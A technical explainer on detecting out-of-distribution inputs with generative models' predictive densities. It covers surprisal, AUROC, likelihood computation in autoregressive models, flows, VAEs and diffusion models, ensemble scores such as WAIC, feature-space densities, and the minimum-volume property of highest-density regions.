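# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a generative model's predictive density and highest-density regions

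## Background: unfamiliar inputs and the idea of a density threshold

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than a system's training data. OOD detection is the task of identifying such inputs as they arrive. One long-standing method uses a generative model, which is a model of the data distribution that can generate new samples. Many generative models also assign each new input a predictive density, a number that is high where ordinary data are common and low where they are rare. The method flags every input whose density falls below a threshold. The inputs above the threshold form the model's highest-density region, the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%.

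A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, has no label for a photograph of a house number. Given one, it still outputs probabilities over the labels it does have. These must add up to one, so some animal or vehicle gets the highest probability, occasionally nearly all of it. If the classifier answers "frog", a program that acts on the label cannot distinguish this wrong answer from a correct one.

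Checking the classifier's own confidence does not reliably help. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment by Louizos and Welling in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict a different digit with high confidence. Training shapes a classifier's outputs where the training inputs lie and guarantees nothing about them elsewhere. It is better for the system to flag the strange input and withhold the label. A person can then judge whether the result is reliable and gather more information if necessary. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this can be critical in medical decisions and self-driving vehicles.

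Researchers study this problem under several names, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) puts OOD detection in one framework with anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open set recognition. In *When lookout sees crackle*, Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) start from Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation so unlike the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. They replace this with a definition a computer can check, under which an observation is anomalous if a fresh draw from the density would have an equal or lower density with probability less than some small α. Every density test relies on this substitution, although the two definitions can disagree. An input from a different mechanism can fall where ordinary data are common, and a fraction α of ordinary inputs will be flagged because they fall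 where such data are rare.

### Density and probability

Density applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as a length. The probability that a length equals exactly 0.15 metres, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero. Only a range of values has a positive probability, and one gets it by integrating the density f over the range:

P(c ≤ X ≤ d) = ∫ f(x) dx, from c to d.

*Continuous Random Variables* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) gives the example of a quantity with density 3 between 0 and 1/3 and density 0 elsewhere. The probability of a value between 0.1 and 0.2 is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A density can exceed 1 because only the total area under the curve has to equal 1, and here that area is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

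The same example shows why density depends on units. Density is probability per unit of x, so if x is a length in metres, a density of 3 per metre is the same as 0.003 per millimetre. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel, so its density is probability per unit of volume in 3,072 dimensions. Changing the brightness scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides the density of every image by 255 to the power 3,072, though the pictures are the same. A single density value therefore means nothing by itself. We can still compare two inputs under the same model in the same units, because uniform rescaling preserves their order. Stretching the coordinates unevenly can change the order, and Le Lan and Dinh base a general objection to density tests on that fact.

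The practical reason for taking logarithms is that a density can be too small for a computer to store. Suppose a model's density for an image is a product of 3,072 factors, each equal to 0.5. The product is about 10 to the power −925, far below the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can represent, so the computer rounds it to zero. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, 3,072 × ln 0.5, or about −2,129. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Papers on image models often divide the negative log density by the number of dimensions and report the result in bits per dimension, which is exactly one in this example.

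### Surprisal and entropy

Dropping the minus sign gives the quantity that most density tests really use. The surprisal of a point x is

s(x) = −log f(x),

so a high surprisal means a low density. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, credit the word to Tribus in 1961 and note that statisticians know the same quantity as the log score. Entropy is the expected surprisal of a point drawn from the distribution:

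H = E[−log f(X)].

For the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the surprisal is 0.92 + x²/2 nats. It is 0.92 at the centre, 2.92 at x = 2 and 5.42 at x = 3. Because x² averages 1, the entropy is 1.42 nats. Orloff and Bloom's flat density of 3 has a surprisal of −ln 3, about −1.10 nats, at every point between 0 and 1/3, so its entropy is also −ln 3. A negative surprisal means that the density is above 1 in the chosen units.

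Hyndman and Frazier show that a surprisal threshold on a normal distribution is equivalent to the z-score test, which flags points more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. The two tests differ when the data are skewed or form several clusters. Take an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at −4 and 4, each with standard deviation 1. The overall mean is 0, so a test based on distance from the mean treats 0 as the most ordinary value, even though hardly any data fall there. The surprisal at 0 is 8.92 nats, compared with 1.61 at the centre of either cluster, so a density test would flag it.

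### Bishop's proposal

Bishop (1994) made the original proposal in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. He wrote that a key factor limiting neural networks in many industrial applications was the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, were in his view an important potential source of errors. He investigated how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs, and demonstrated a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty. His example was the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with other fluids.

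The rule that later authors take from him needs a second model beside the classifier, a density p(x) fitted to the training inputs without their labels. The system computes p(x) for each new input and withholds its prediction if p(x) is below a threshold λ. As Le Lan and Dinh describe the rule, one can choose λ so that the inputs with density above it contain a set share of the probability, such as 95%. The density model can be as simple as a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every training point and averages the bumps.

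Nalisnick and colleagues give the intuition that where the density is low, the classifier probably did not see enough examples to make a reliable decision. This reasoning infers few examples from low density and an unreliable answer from few examples, and either inference can be wrong. An estimated density is only a guide to where the training data lie, and Hyndman and Frazier warn that such estimates are especially fragile in regions of low density, which is where the test has to work. A classifier may also handle a rare input correctly, in which case rejecting the input withholds a correct answer. The rule also does not prevent errors on ordinary inputs, since a cat that looks like a dog can have a normal density.

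The rule is also one-sided. It treats inputs at the peak of the density as the safest and never rejects an input because its density is too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, knew of no earlier work on density thresholds that flagged points for abnormally high density. This omission came to look like a problem when researchers found image models that gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than the pictures of animals and vehicles they were trained on.

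### Measuring how well a test works

A test can wrongly flag an ordinary input or miss an OOD one. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags. For example, five ordinary inputs might have surprisals of 1.0, 1.4, 2.1, 2.6 and 4.0 nats, and four OOD inputs might have surprisals of 2.3, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.0 nats. The test flags every input whose surprisal is above a threshold, or equivalently, whose density is below a corresponding threshold.

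| Surprisal threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| 3.0 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 4.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes the trade-off in one number. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher outlier score than a random ordinary one. In the example there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of an ordinary and an OOD input. The OOD input at 2.3 scores higher than three ordinary inputs, the one at 3.5 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC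 of 0.85. Ranking at random gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more ordinary than the ordinary ones.

A test with a good AUROC can still be impractical when OOD inputs are rare, because most of the inputs it flags may be false alarms. For example, if 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, a test with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them but also flags 4,995 ordinary inputs, so fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs are OOD.

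Ordinary data are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. Hyndman and Frazier define their cut-off so that this rate equals a chosen α when all the observations come from the assumed distribution. The detection rate is harder to estimate. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, stress that the ROC curve requires labelled data, which here means actual examples of OOD inputs. A published detection rate or AUROC therefore describes one particular pairing of ordinary and OOD data, and may not predict performance on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

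### One input or a batch

It matters whether a test judges inputs one at a time or in groups, because the surprisals of a group of M inputs can be averaged, and the average fluctuates less than a single surprisal by a factor of the square root of M. Nalisnick and colleagues designed their 2019 test to check whether a whole batch of M inputs, where M may be 1, came from the model's distribution.

Suppose the ordinary data follow the standard normal distribution and the OOD data follow a wider normal distribution with standard deviation 1.5. Under the ordinary model, the average surprisal is 2.04 nats for OOD inputs and 1.42 for ordinary inputs. The surprisal of a single ordinary input has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the gap of 0.62 is easy to miss with one input. For the average of 100 inputs, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.07, and the same gap is almost nine standard deviations.

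Although a batch test can detect that a data source has changed, it cannot pick out the one house number in a stream of animal photographs, because a single OOD input among 99 ordinary ones barely changes the average. In the example, an input at x = 3 would shift the average by about 0.04 nats, well within the ordinary fluctuation. A classifier that must accept or refuse each image needs a test for single inputs, and good results on batches are weak evidence that such a test will work.

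### The image sets

In most experiments on image models, researchers fit a model to one public image collection, treat held-out images from it as ordinary, and use a second collection as the OOD inputs. Both collections must share an image format, because a model of images made of 3,072 numbers cannot assign a density to an image made of 784. The following collections are used often.

- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of animals and vehicles, such as frogs, horses, ships and trucks, at 32 by 32 pixels.
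- CIFAR-100 holds photographs of the same size in a hundred classes, which makes it a close and difficult neighbour of CIFAR-10.
- SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, holds colour images of the digits on house fronts, also at 32 by 32 pixels.
- MNIST holds handwritten digits in shades of grey, at 28 by 28 pixels.
- FashionMNIST copies that format with pictures of clothing, shoes and bags.
- NotMNIST copies it with the letters A to J in many typefaces.
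- CelebA holds photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers shrink when they want to compare them with smaller images such as those in SVHN.

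## How a generative model supplies an approximate predictive density

A density test on images needs a model that can output a density for an array of thousands of numbers. Researchers mostly use four families of neural network: autoregressive models, normalizing flows, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, are unsuitable because they cannot calculate a density (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*).

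Papers on these models usually write the density as p(x), or as p(x|θ) to show that it depends on the network's fitted parameters θ. Some families compute log p(x|θ) exactly, while others only estimate it or bound it from below. Exact computation gives the fitted model's density, which can still be very different from the true density of the data.

### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of D numbers and predicts each number from the ones before it. By the chain rule of probability, the log density of the image is the sum of the D conditional terms:

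log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}).

Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white. The model gives the first pixel a probability of 0.5 of being white, and gives the second a probability of 0.9 of being white if the first one is. Two white pixels then have probability 0.45, with a logarithm of −0.80, and a white pixel followed by a black one has probability 0.05, with a logarithm of −3.00. Adding the logarithms of the pixels' conditional probabilities gives the model's log-probability for the image exactly. A network such as PixelCNN can do this quickly, computing every term in one pass, because all the pixels of a test image are already known. Generating an image takes much longer, since the network has to produce each pixel before it can compute the probabilities for the next.

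PixelCNN outputs a probability for each of a pixel's 256 possible values, so the result is strictly a probability, not a density. The other families usually model continuous quantities, so researchers add uniform random noise, one brightness step wide, to every pixel before fitting them. Without this step, called uniform dequantization, a continuous model could raise its density without limit by concentrating it on the 256 exact values.

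### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into an array z of the same size. The density of z is known in advance and is usually a standard normal in every dimension. The density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. For example, suppose z = f(x) = 2x in one dimension, where z follows the standard normal distribution. At x = 0, z is also 0 and its density is 0.399. Because f doubles lengths, the same probability occupies half the length in x, so the density of x is twice as high, 0.798.

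The determinant is the slowest part to compute. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) explains that the time grows with the cube of D for a general matrix. One image of 3,072 numbers would therefore take roughly 29 billion operations. Practical flows restrict f so that this time grows at most in proportion to D. *Transformer Neural Autoregressive Flows* (2024) describes one such restriction, which lets each output depend only on the inputs up to its own position. The Jacobian is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

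Glow, a normalizing flow used in many OOD experiments, stacks layers that are easy to invert and whose Jacobian determinants are quick to compute. It gives an exact density, apart from rounding error, in a single pass. But every layer must be invertible and preserve the number of dimensions, which rules out many otherwise useful network designs.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each image through a short vector z of hidden variables. A decoder network defines p(x|z), the density of an image given z, and a prior p(z) sets how common each z is. The density of an image adds up all the ways of producing it:

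p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

With a neural decoder this integral is intractable. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes values of z that could have produced x, drawn from a distribution q(z|x). Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the quantity that training maximizes, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

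ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x).

The expectation, taken over z drawn from the encoder, is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution differs from the prior. The bound is tight only if q(z|x) matches the true distribution of z given x.

Burda and colleagues tightened the bound in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015). Their method draws K values of z from the encoder, computes the weight w = p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x) for each, and takes the logarithm of the average weight. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), but the expected value of its logarithm is lower than log p(x). If w is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, for example, p(x) is 0.00505 and log p(x) is −5.29. The bound is −6.91 with one draw, which is the ordinary ELBO, and −6.10 with two. More draws can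 only tighten the bound, but each requires a decoder pass. According to *Hierarchical Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2019), the bound stays strictly below log p(x) for any finite K unless the encoder's distribution is exactly right.

The gap can differ between ordinary and unfamiliar images, which is a problem for OOD detection. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato argue that a single fitted encoder does not generalize to OOD inputs and assigns high probability to wrong values of z. If so, the computed density of an OOD image will be too low. This error happens to help detection, but it comes from the encoder and would shrink with a better one.

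### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds increasing amounts of noise to the images until only noise remains, while a network learns the gradient of the log density of the noisy images at every noise level. This gradient is called the score and is unrelated to an outlier score. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small random steps.

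The standard derivation gives only a lower bound on log p(x), much as for a VAE. Some OOD tests use such a bound directly, including the single-image test in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025). A different calculation comes from Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. They showed that for every random noising process there is a deterministic process with the same distribution of images at each time t. It follows the probability-flow equation

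dx/dt = v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x),

where f and g are fixed functions that describe the noising process and p_t is the density of the noisy images at time t. Because the process is deterministic and reversible, it works as a normalizing flow in continuous time, and the log density of an image is

log p₀(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫ ∇·v(x(t), t) dt, from 0 to T.

A numerical solver maps the image to noise, computes the log density of that noise under a normal distribution, and adds the divergence ∇·v integrated along the path. The divergence is the rate at which the flow expands volume, and its integral takes the place of the log determinant.

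The divergence is a sum of D partial derivatives, too many to compute one by one at every step. The Skilling–Hutchinson estimator instead draws a random vector ε and computes εᵀJε, where J is now the Jacobian of v. This takes about as much computation as one more pass through the network. For example, if J has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the divergence is 1 + 4 = 5. If the entries of ε are randomly 1 or −1, the estimate is 10 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ. The estimate is right on average, but a single draw can be far off. The solver also adds numerical error, which smaller steps reduce.

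Apart from these two errors, the resulting likelihood is exact, as Song and colleagues say, but only for the deterministic process. The same network also defines a random process, and *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) distinguishes the densities of the two. They coincide if the network has learned the score perfectly. Otherwise, the usual training objective does not guarantee that the deterministic density is close to that of the data, according to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022). Training on this density directly would mean solving the equation at every optimization step, which can require too much computation to be practical for large models.

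The method of calculation can make a large difference to the surprisal, as Song and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show. For an existing diffusion model, the probability-flow calculation gave 3.28 bits per dimension, while the upper bounds previously reported for the model's two versions were 3.70 and 3.75. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the bounds were for undisturbed pixel values and the new figure was for dequantized ones, but a gap of 0.42 bits per dimension amounts to almost 900 nats for a whole image. The choice of model makes a similar difference. Glow had a surprisal of 3.35 bits per dimension and the best diffusion model 2.99, a difference of about 770 nats per image.

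| Model family | What one computes | Accuracy for the fitted model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Sum of conditional terms | Exact | One pass, but slow generation |
| Normalizing flow | Density of z and a log determinant | Exact | One pass, but only invertible layers |
| Variational autoencoder | ELBO or K-draw bound | Lower bound, estimated by sampling | One encoder pass and K decoder passes |
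| Diffusion | Probability-flow integral | Solver error and a random divergence estimate | Many network passes per image |

### Averaging over several models

All these calculations use one fitted set of parameters. A second training run on the same data would end with different parameters and a different density, and the disagreement is likely to be largest where training data are scarce. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty by a posterior distribution p(θ|data), which weights every parameter value by its plausibility given the training data. The posterior predictive density averages over it:

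p(x|data) = ∫ p(x|θ) p(θ|data) dθ ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x|θ_k).

One can compute the integral exactly for simple models. Suppose four observations with a mean of 0 come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The single best fit is the standard normal, which puts 95% of its probability within 1.96 of zero. If all values of the true mean were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior predictive density is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1/4, and its 95% region extends to 2.19 on either side of zero. A test using this region would accept inputs between 1.96 and 2.19 from zero that a test using the best fit would flag, which is reasonable after only four observations.

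For a neural network, the integral cannot be computed exactly, so K sampled models approximate the posterior. They can come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw parameter values approximately in proportion to their plausibility. A simpler option is to train K networks separately from different random starting points. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) trained five networks this way, each on the full training set, and used them as a proxy for posterior samples.

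In high dimensions the average behaves oddly. Suppose three models give an image log densities of −3000, −3020 and −3050. The logarithm of their average density is

−3000 + log[(1 + e⁻²⁰ + e⁻⁵⁰)/3] ≈ −3000 − log 3 ≈ −3001.1.

The second model's density is about two billionths of the first's, so it adds practically nothing to the average, and the third adds even less. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the model that assigns the highest density. However much the models disagree, the log of the average density is at most log K (1.1 nats for three models, 1.6 for five) below that model's log density. Such large gaps between models arise easily, since 50 nats spread over 3,072 dimensions is only 0.016 nats per dimension.

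Averaging the densities of an ensemble is unsuitable for OOD detection. If one model out of five assigns an image a high enough density, the detector will accept the image as in-distribution, however low its density under the other four. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato state that this averaging does not help with OOD inputs, citing the 2018 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues.

### Scores that penalize disagreement

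Choi and colleagues proposed to use the disagreement itself. Their score borrows the form of the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a statistic that corrects a model's fit to its training data to estimate its fit to new data:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x|θ_k) − variance of log p(x|θ_k),

with both taken across the ensemble. A low value marks an input as OOD. In the example, the mean log density is −3023.3 and the variance is 422.2, so the score is −3445.6. Now take a second image, to which the three models give −3040, −3042 and −3044. Its average density is far lower than the first image's, with a logarithm of −3041.0, but its WAIC score is much higher, −3044.7, because the models nearly agree. Since the variance grows with the square of the disagreement, it can easily outweigh the mean in high dimensions.

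WAIC reportedly detected OOD images much better than a single model's density in several tests. With five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.075, far below chance, to 1.00 for SVHN, and from 0.756 to 0.997 for CelebA. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST rose from 0.423 to 0.766. On credit card transactions, where the OOD inputs were fraudulent payments, the ensemble made almost no difference, scoring 0.947 against 0.946 for a single model. Neither WAIC nor a single model's density could distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from the same photographs turned upside down.

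Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked so well. In a toy experiment with ensembles of fitted normal distributions, the score was highest at the centre and fell steadily outwards, as the plain density does, so WAIC should share the weaknesses of a one-sided density test. They tentatively attributed the image results to the density of SVHN images being very sensitive to a network's starting parameters and design, which leads the models to assign different densities to the same images.

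In their 2019 work, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce Choi and colleagues' central result with WAIC. They also trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10, but every SVHN score overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or exceeded them. They identified two differences from the original setup, the optimization algorithm and the use of early stopping, and found that neither mattered. They left WAIC out of their comparisons. If the explanation by Choi and colleagues is right, such a failure is not surprising, because nothing in training controls how much the models disagree about images they have never seen.

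Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's Bayesian VAE is meant to obtain this disagreement from something closer to a real posterior. They put a prior on the network's parameters and sample the parameters with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that works on small batches of data. They run the chain for one epoch, a full pass over the training data, and then save a set of parameters after each further epoch. One design combines many sampled decoders with a single encoder. The other also samples encoders, because a single encoder may be confidently wrong on OOD inputs. Both designs use importance sampling to estimate p(x|θ_k) for each sampled model.

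Their score discards the level of the density and keeps only the disagreement. Each model gets a weight w_k, equal to its density for x divided by the sum of all the models' densities, and the score is

D(x) = 1 / Σ w_k².

D(x) can be read as the effective number of models that account for the input. It equals K when all K models assign the input the same density and 1 when a single model has all the weight. A low value marks the input as OOD. The image with log densities of −3000, −3020 and −3050 scores 1.00. The image with −3040, −3042 and −3044 scores 1.31 out of 3, so gaps of two nats already count as substantial disagreement.

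Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato compared both designs with the plain density and with WAIC, using convolutional VAEs throughout. The entries in the table are AUROCs. In the last row, eight FashionMNIST classes are the ordinary data and the other two are OOD, and the AUROCs are averaged over five choices of the two OOD classes.

| Ordinary data / OOD data | Single encoder | Sampled encoders | Plain density | WAIC |
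|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.557 | 0.541 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.807 | 0.814 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| FashionMNIST, held-out classes | 0.693 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.446 |

Because the models differ and the SVHN pairing is reversed, the low WAIC figures are not a second failed replication of the Glow result. The closest overlap is FashionMNIST against MNIST, where both studies used VAEs, though of different designs, and WAIC scored 0.766 in one and 0.541 in the other. The Bayesian VAE did much better than the plain density on the first two pairings, but the held-out classes remained difficult. Unfamiliar clothing resembles familiar clothing, so the sampled models may differ little in the likelihoods they assign it.

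### Densities of features instead of pixels

Better density models have not solved the problem for raw images. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and computed its probability-flow density, but SVHN images still had lower surprisals than CIFAR-10 images. Two studies from 2025 therefore fit the density to features, which are the numbers that a trained image network (the encoder) computes from each image.

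In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) used the 512 numbers from the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, as features. They rescaled the features, trained a diffusion model on the ordinary data's features, and computed log densities with a 50-step solver. Their model has no decoder and produces no images. They tested it on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that separates near-OOD data, which resemble the ordinary images, from far-OOD data. For example, when CIFAR-10 is the ordinary data, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN is far. The table gives AUROCs as near/far and includes two simpler methods on the same features: a normal distribution that treats every feature as independent, and the distance to the nearest training examples.

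| Ordinary data | Diffusion density | Normal distribution | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.906 / 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.802 / 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522 / 0.638 | 0.709 / 0.772 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

On the notorious pairing of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the diffusion density reached an AUROC of 0.933. Using features instead of pixels clearly helped, but nearest neighbours did better than the diffusion model on average in all six comparisons. On ImageNet-200, which has photographs in 200 classes, the diffusion density performed close to chance on near-OOD data and did worse than even the independent normal distribution. Järve and colleagues suspect that the network was too small or insufficiently trained for 200 classes. Training the network took about 19 hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet-200 and a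 little over three hours for each CIFAR set, while fitting the normal distribution took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

Ding and colleagues obtained stronger results with larger encoders. They used ImageNet-1K as the ordinary data and averaged results over four OOD collections. With features from a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the diffusion density had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.925 for nearest neighbours. Training took about 12 minutes, and the model could score features from 1,500 images per second. With features from another transformer, trained without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, the average fell to 0.638. The choice of encoder generally made more difference than the choice of detection method. In a test on medical images, with healthy tissue as the ordinary data and tumours as OOD, the AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained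 on tissue images and 0.613 with one trained on everyday photographs.

A density fitted to features cannot detect a difference that the encoder has discarded. Choi and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel of each image. Any two images with the same first pixel would have the same features and the same density, even if one showed a frog and the other a house number.

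## The highest-density region and why it is the smallest

A density f, whether over pixels or features, does not by itself settle which inputs to flag. A density test also needs a boundary between the inputs it accepts and those it flags, and the highest-density region (HDR) is one way to draw it. The definition starts from a level set, the set of all points whose density is at least some constant c:

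R(c) = {x : f(x) ≥ c}.

If f were the height of a landscape, R(c) would be all the land at or above the contour line for height c. Raising c shrinks this region or leaves it unchanged, so the probability inside it can only fall or stay the same. Otto and Kahle, in *ggdensity*, follow a 1996 paper by Hyndman and define f_α as the largest constant c for which R(c) holds probability at least 1 − α. The 100(1 − α)% HDR is then

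R = {x : f(x) ≥ f_α}.

For the standard normal distribution and α = 0.05, f_α is 0.058 and R is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The HDR test flags every point outside R, so its false-alarm rate on data drawn from f is at most α.

### Why no smaller region holds the same probability

Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability of a continuous distribution. The table lists some for the standard normal distribution, most of them from Otto and Kahle.

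| Region holding 95% | Total length |
|---|---|
| Everything below 1.645 | Infinite |
| −2.326 to 1.751 | 4.08 |
| −2.054 to 1.881 | 3.93 |
| −1.960 to 1.960 (the HDR) | 3.92 |
| Everything except −0.063 to 0.063 | Infinite |

Any of these regions would give a test with a false-alarm rate of 5%. With the last one, the test would flag only the values closest to the mean. Le Lan and Dinh ask how to choose among these regions so that the result matches our intuition about outliers. The HDR is the one with the smallest volume, where volume means length in one dimension, area in two, and so on.

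The proof takes only a few lines. Let A be any other region that holds at least as much probability as R, and set aside the part that A and R share. The rest of A, written A∖R, must hold at least as much probability as the rest of R, written R∖A. The density is below f_α everywhere in A∖R, because those points are outside R, and it is at least f_α everywhere in R∖A. Since probability is density integrated over volume,

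f_α · vol(R∖A) ≤ P(R∖A) ≤ P(A∖R) ≤ f_α · vol(A∖R).

Dividing by f_α and adding back the volume of the shared part, A∩R, gives vol(R) ≤ vol(A). If A∖R has positive volume, the last inequality in the chain is strict, so A has strictly larger volume than R.

The interval from −1.751 to 2.326 illustrates the argument. Compared with the HDR, it adds the stretch from 1.96 to 2.326 and leaves out the stretch from −1.96 to −1.751. Both stretches hold 1.5% of the probability, but the added one is 0.37 long and the omitted one is 0.21 long, because the density is lower further from the centre.

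An HDR includes points in order of decreasing density, so it contains the mode, the point of highest density, for every α below 1, as Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*.

### A distribution with two peaks

The HDR of a single normal distribution is also the interval that leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. The two differ for the earlier mixture with peaks at −4 and 4, whose density is

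f(x) = ½φ(x + 4) + ½φ(x − 4),

where φ is the standard normal density. Near either peak the other component contributes almost nothing, so the 95% HDR is very close to two intervals of half-width 1.96:

R ≈ [−5.96, −2.04] ∪ [2.04, 5.96].

The threshold is the density at the ends of these intervals, ½φ(1.96), or about 0.029. At 0, the mean of the distribution, the density is φ(4), or about 0.00013. This is less than 1/200 of the threshold, so the HDR test flags 0.

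The equal-tailed interval, which cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end, runs from about −5.64 to 5.64 and contains 0. It is 11.29 long, while the two pieces of the HDR have a total length of 7.84. The interval is longer because it includes the gap between the peaks, from −2.04 to 2.04, which is 4.08 long but holds only 2.5% of the probability. The HDR leaves out the gap and instead includes two strips just beyond the interval's ends, which hold the same 2.5% in a combined length of 0.63.

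Hyndman and Frazier note that a point lies outside the 100(1 − α)% HDR if the probability that a fresh draw has an equal or lower density than the point is α or less. This one probability therefore determines which HDRs, of any size, contain the point. For 0 it is about 0.00007, so 0 is outside even the 99.99% region. The two intervals meet only when the density threshold drops to 0.00013.

Disconnected regions are an advantage for detecting unusual inputs, although Otto and Kahle list them among the drawbacks of HDRs because a single interval is easier to describe. If the peaks moved out to −40 and 40, the equal-tailed interval would grow to a length of about 83, almost all of it empty, while the HDR would keep its total length of 7.84. The variance would also rise enormously, even though the data were just as concentrated around the two peaks. Partly for this reason, Goring and colleagues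 measure uncertainty by the volume of the HDR.

### Flat densities and minimum-volume sets

An HDR can hold more probability than requested if the density has a flat stretch. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has density 1 at every point in the interval, so a level set contains either all of the interval or none of it. Its 95% HDR is the whole interval and holds 100% of the probability. The shorter interval from 0.025 to 0.975 holds exactly 95%. The proof still holds because it compares R only with regions that hold at least as much probability as R does.

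O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, distinguishes the minimum coverage requested from the actual coverage. The two are equal if the probability P(f(X) ≥ a) changes continuously with a, but may differ if it jumps, as it does for flat densities and discrete variables. For example, suppose a histogram has density 0.9 between 0 and 1 and density 0.1 between 1 and 2. The first bar holds only 90% of the probability, so the 95% HDR must also include the whole second bar, because its points are all tied at the same density. A test that flags inputs outside this region has a false-alarm rate of zero instead of 5%, and it misses every OOD input between 0 and 2. Exact ties are unlikely in the continuous densities that normalizing flows and diffusion models produce.

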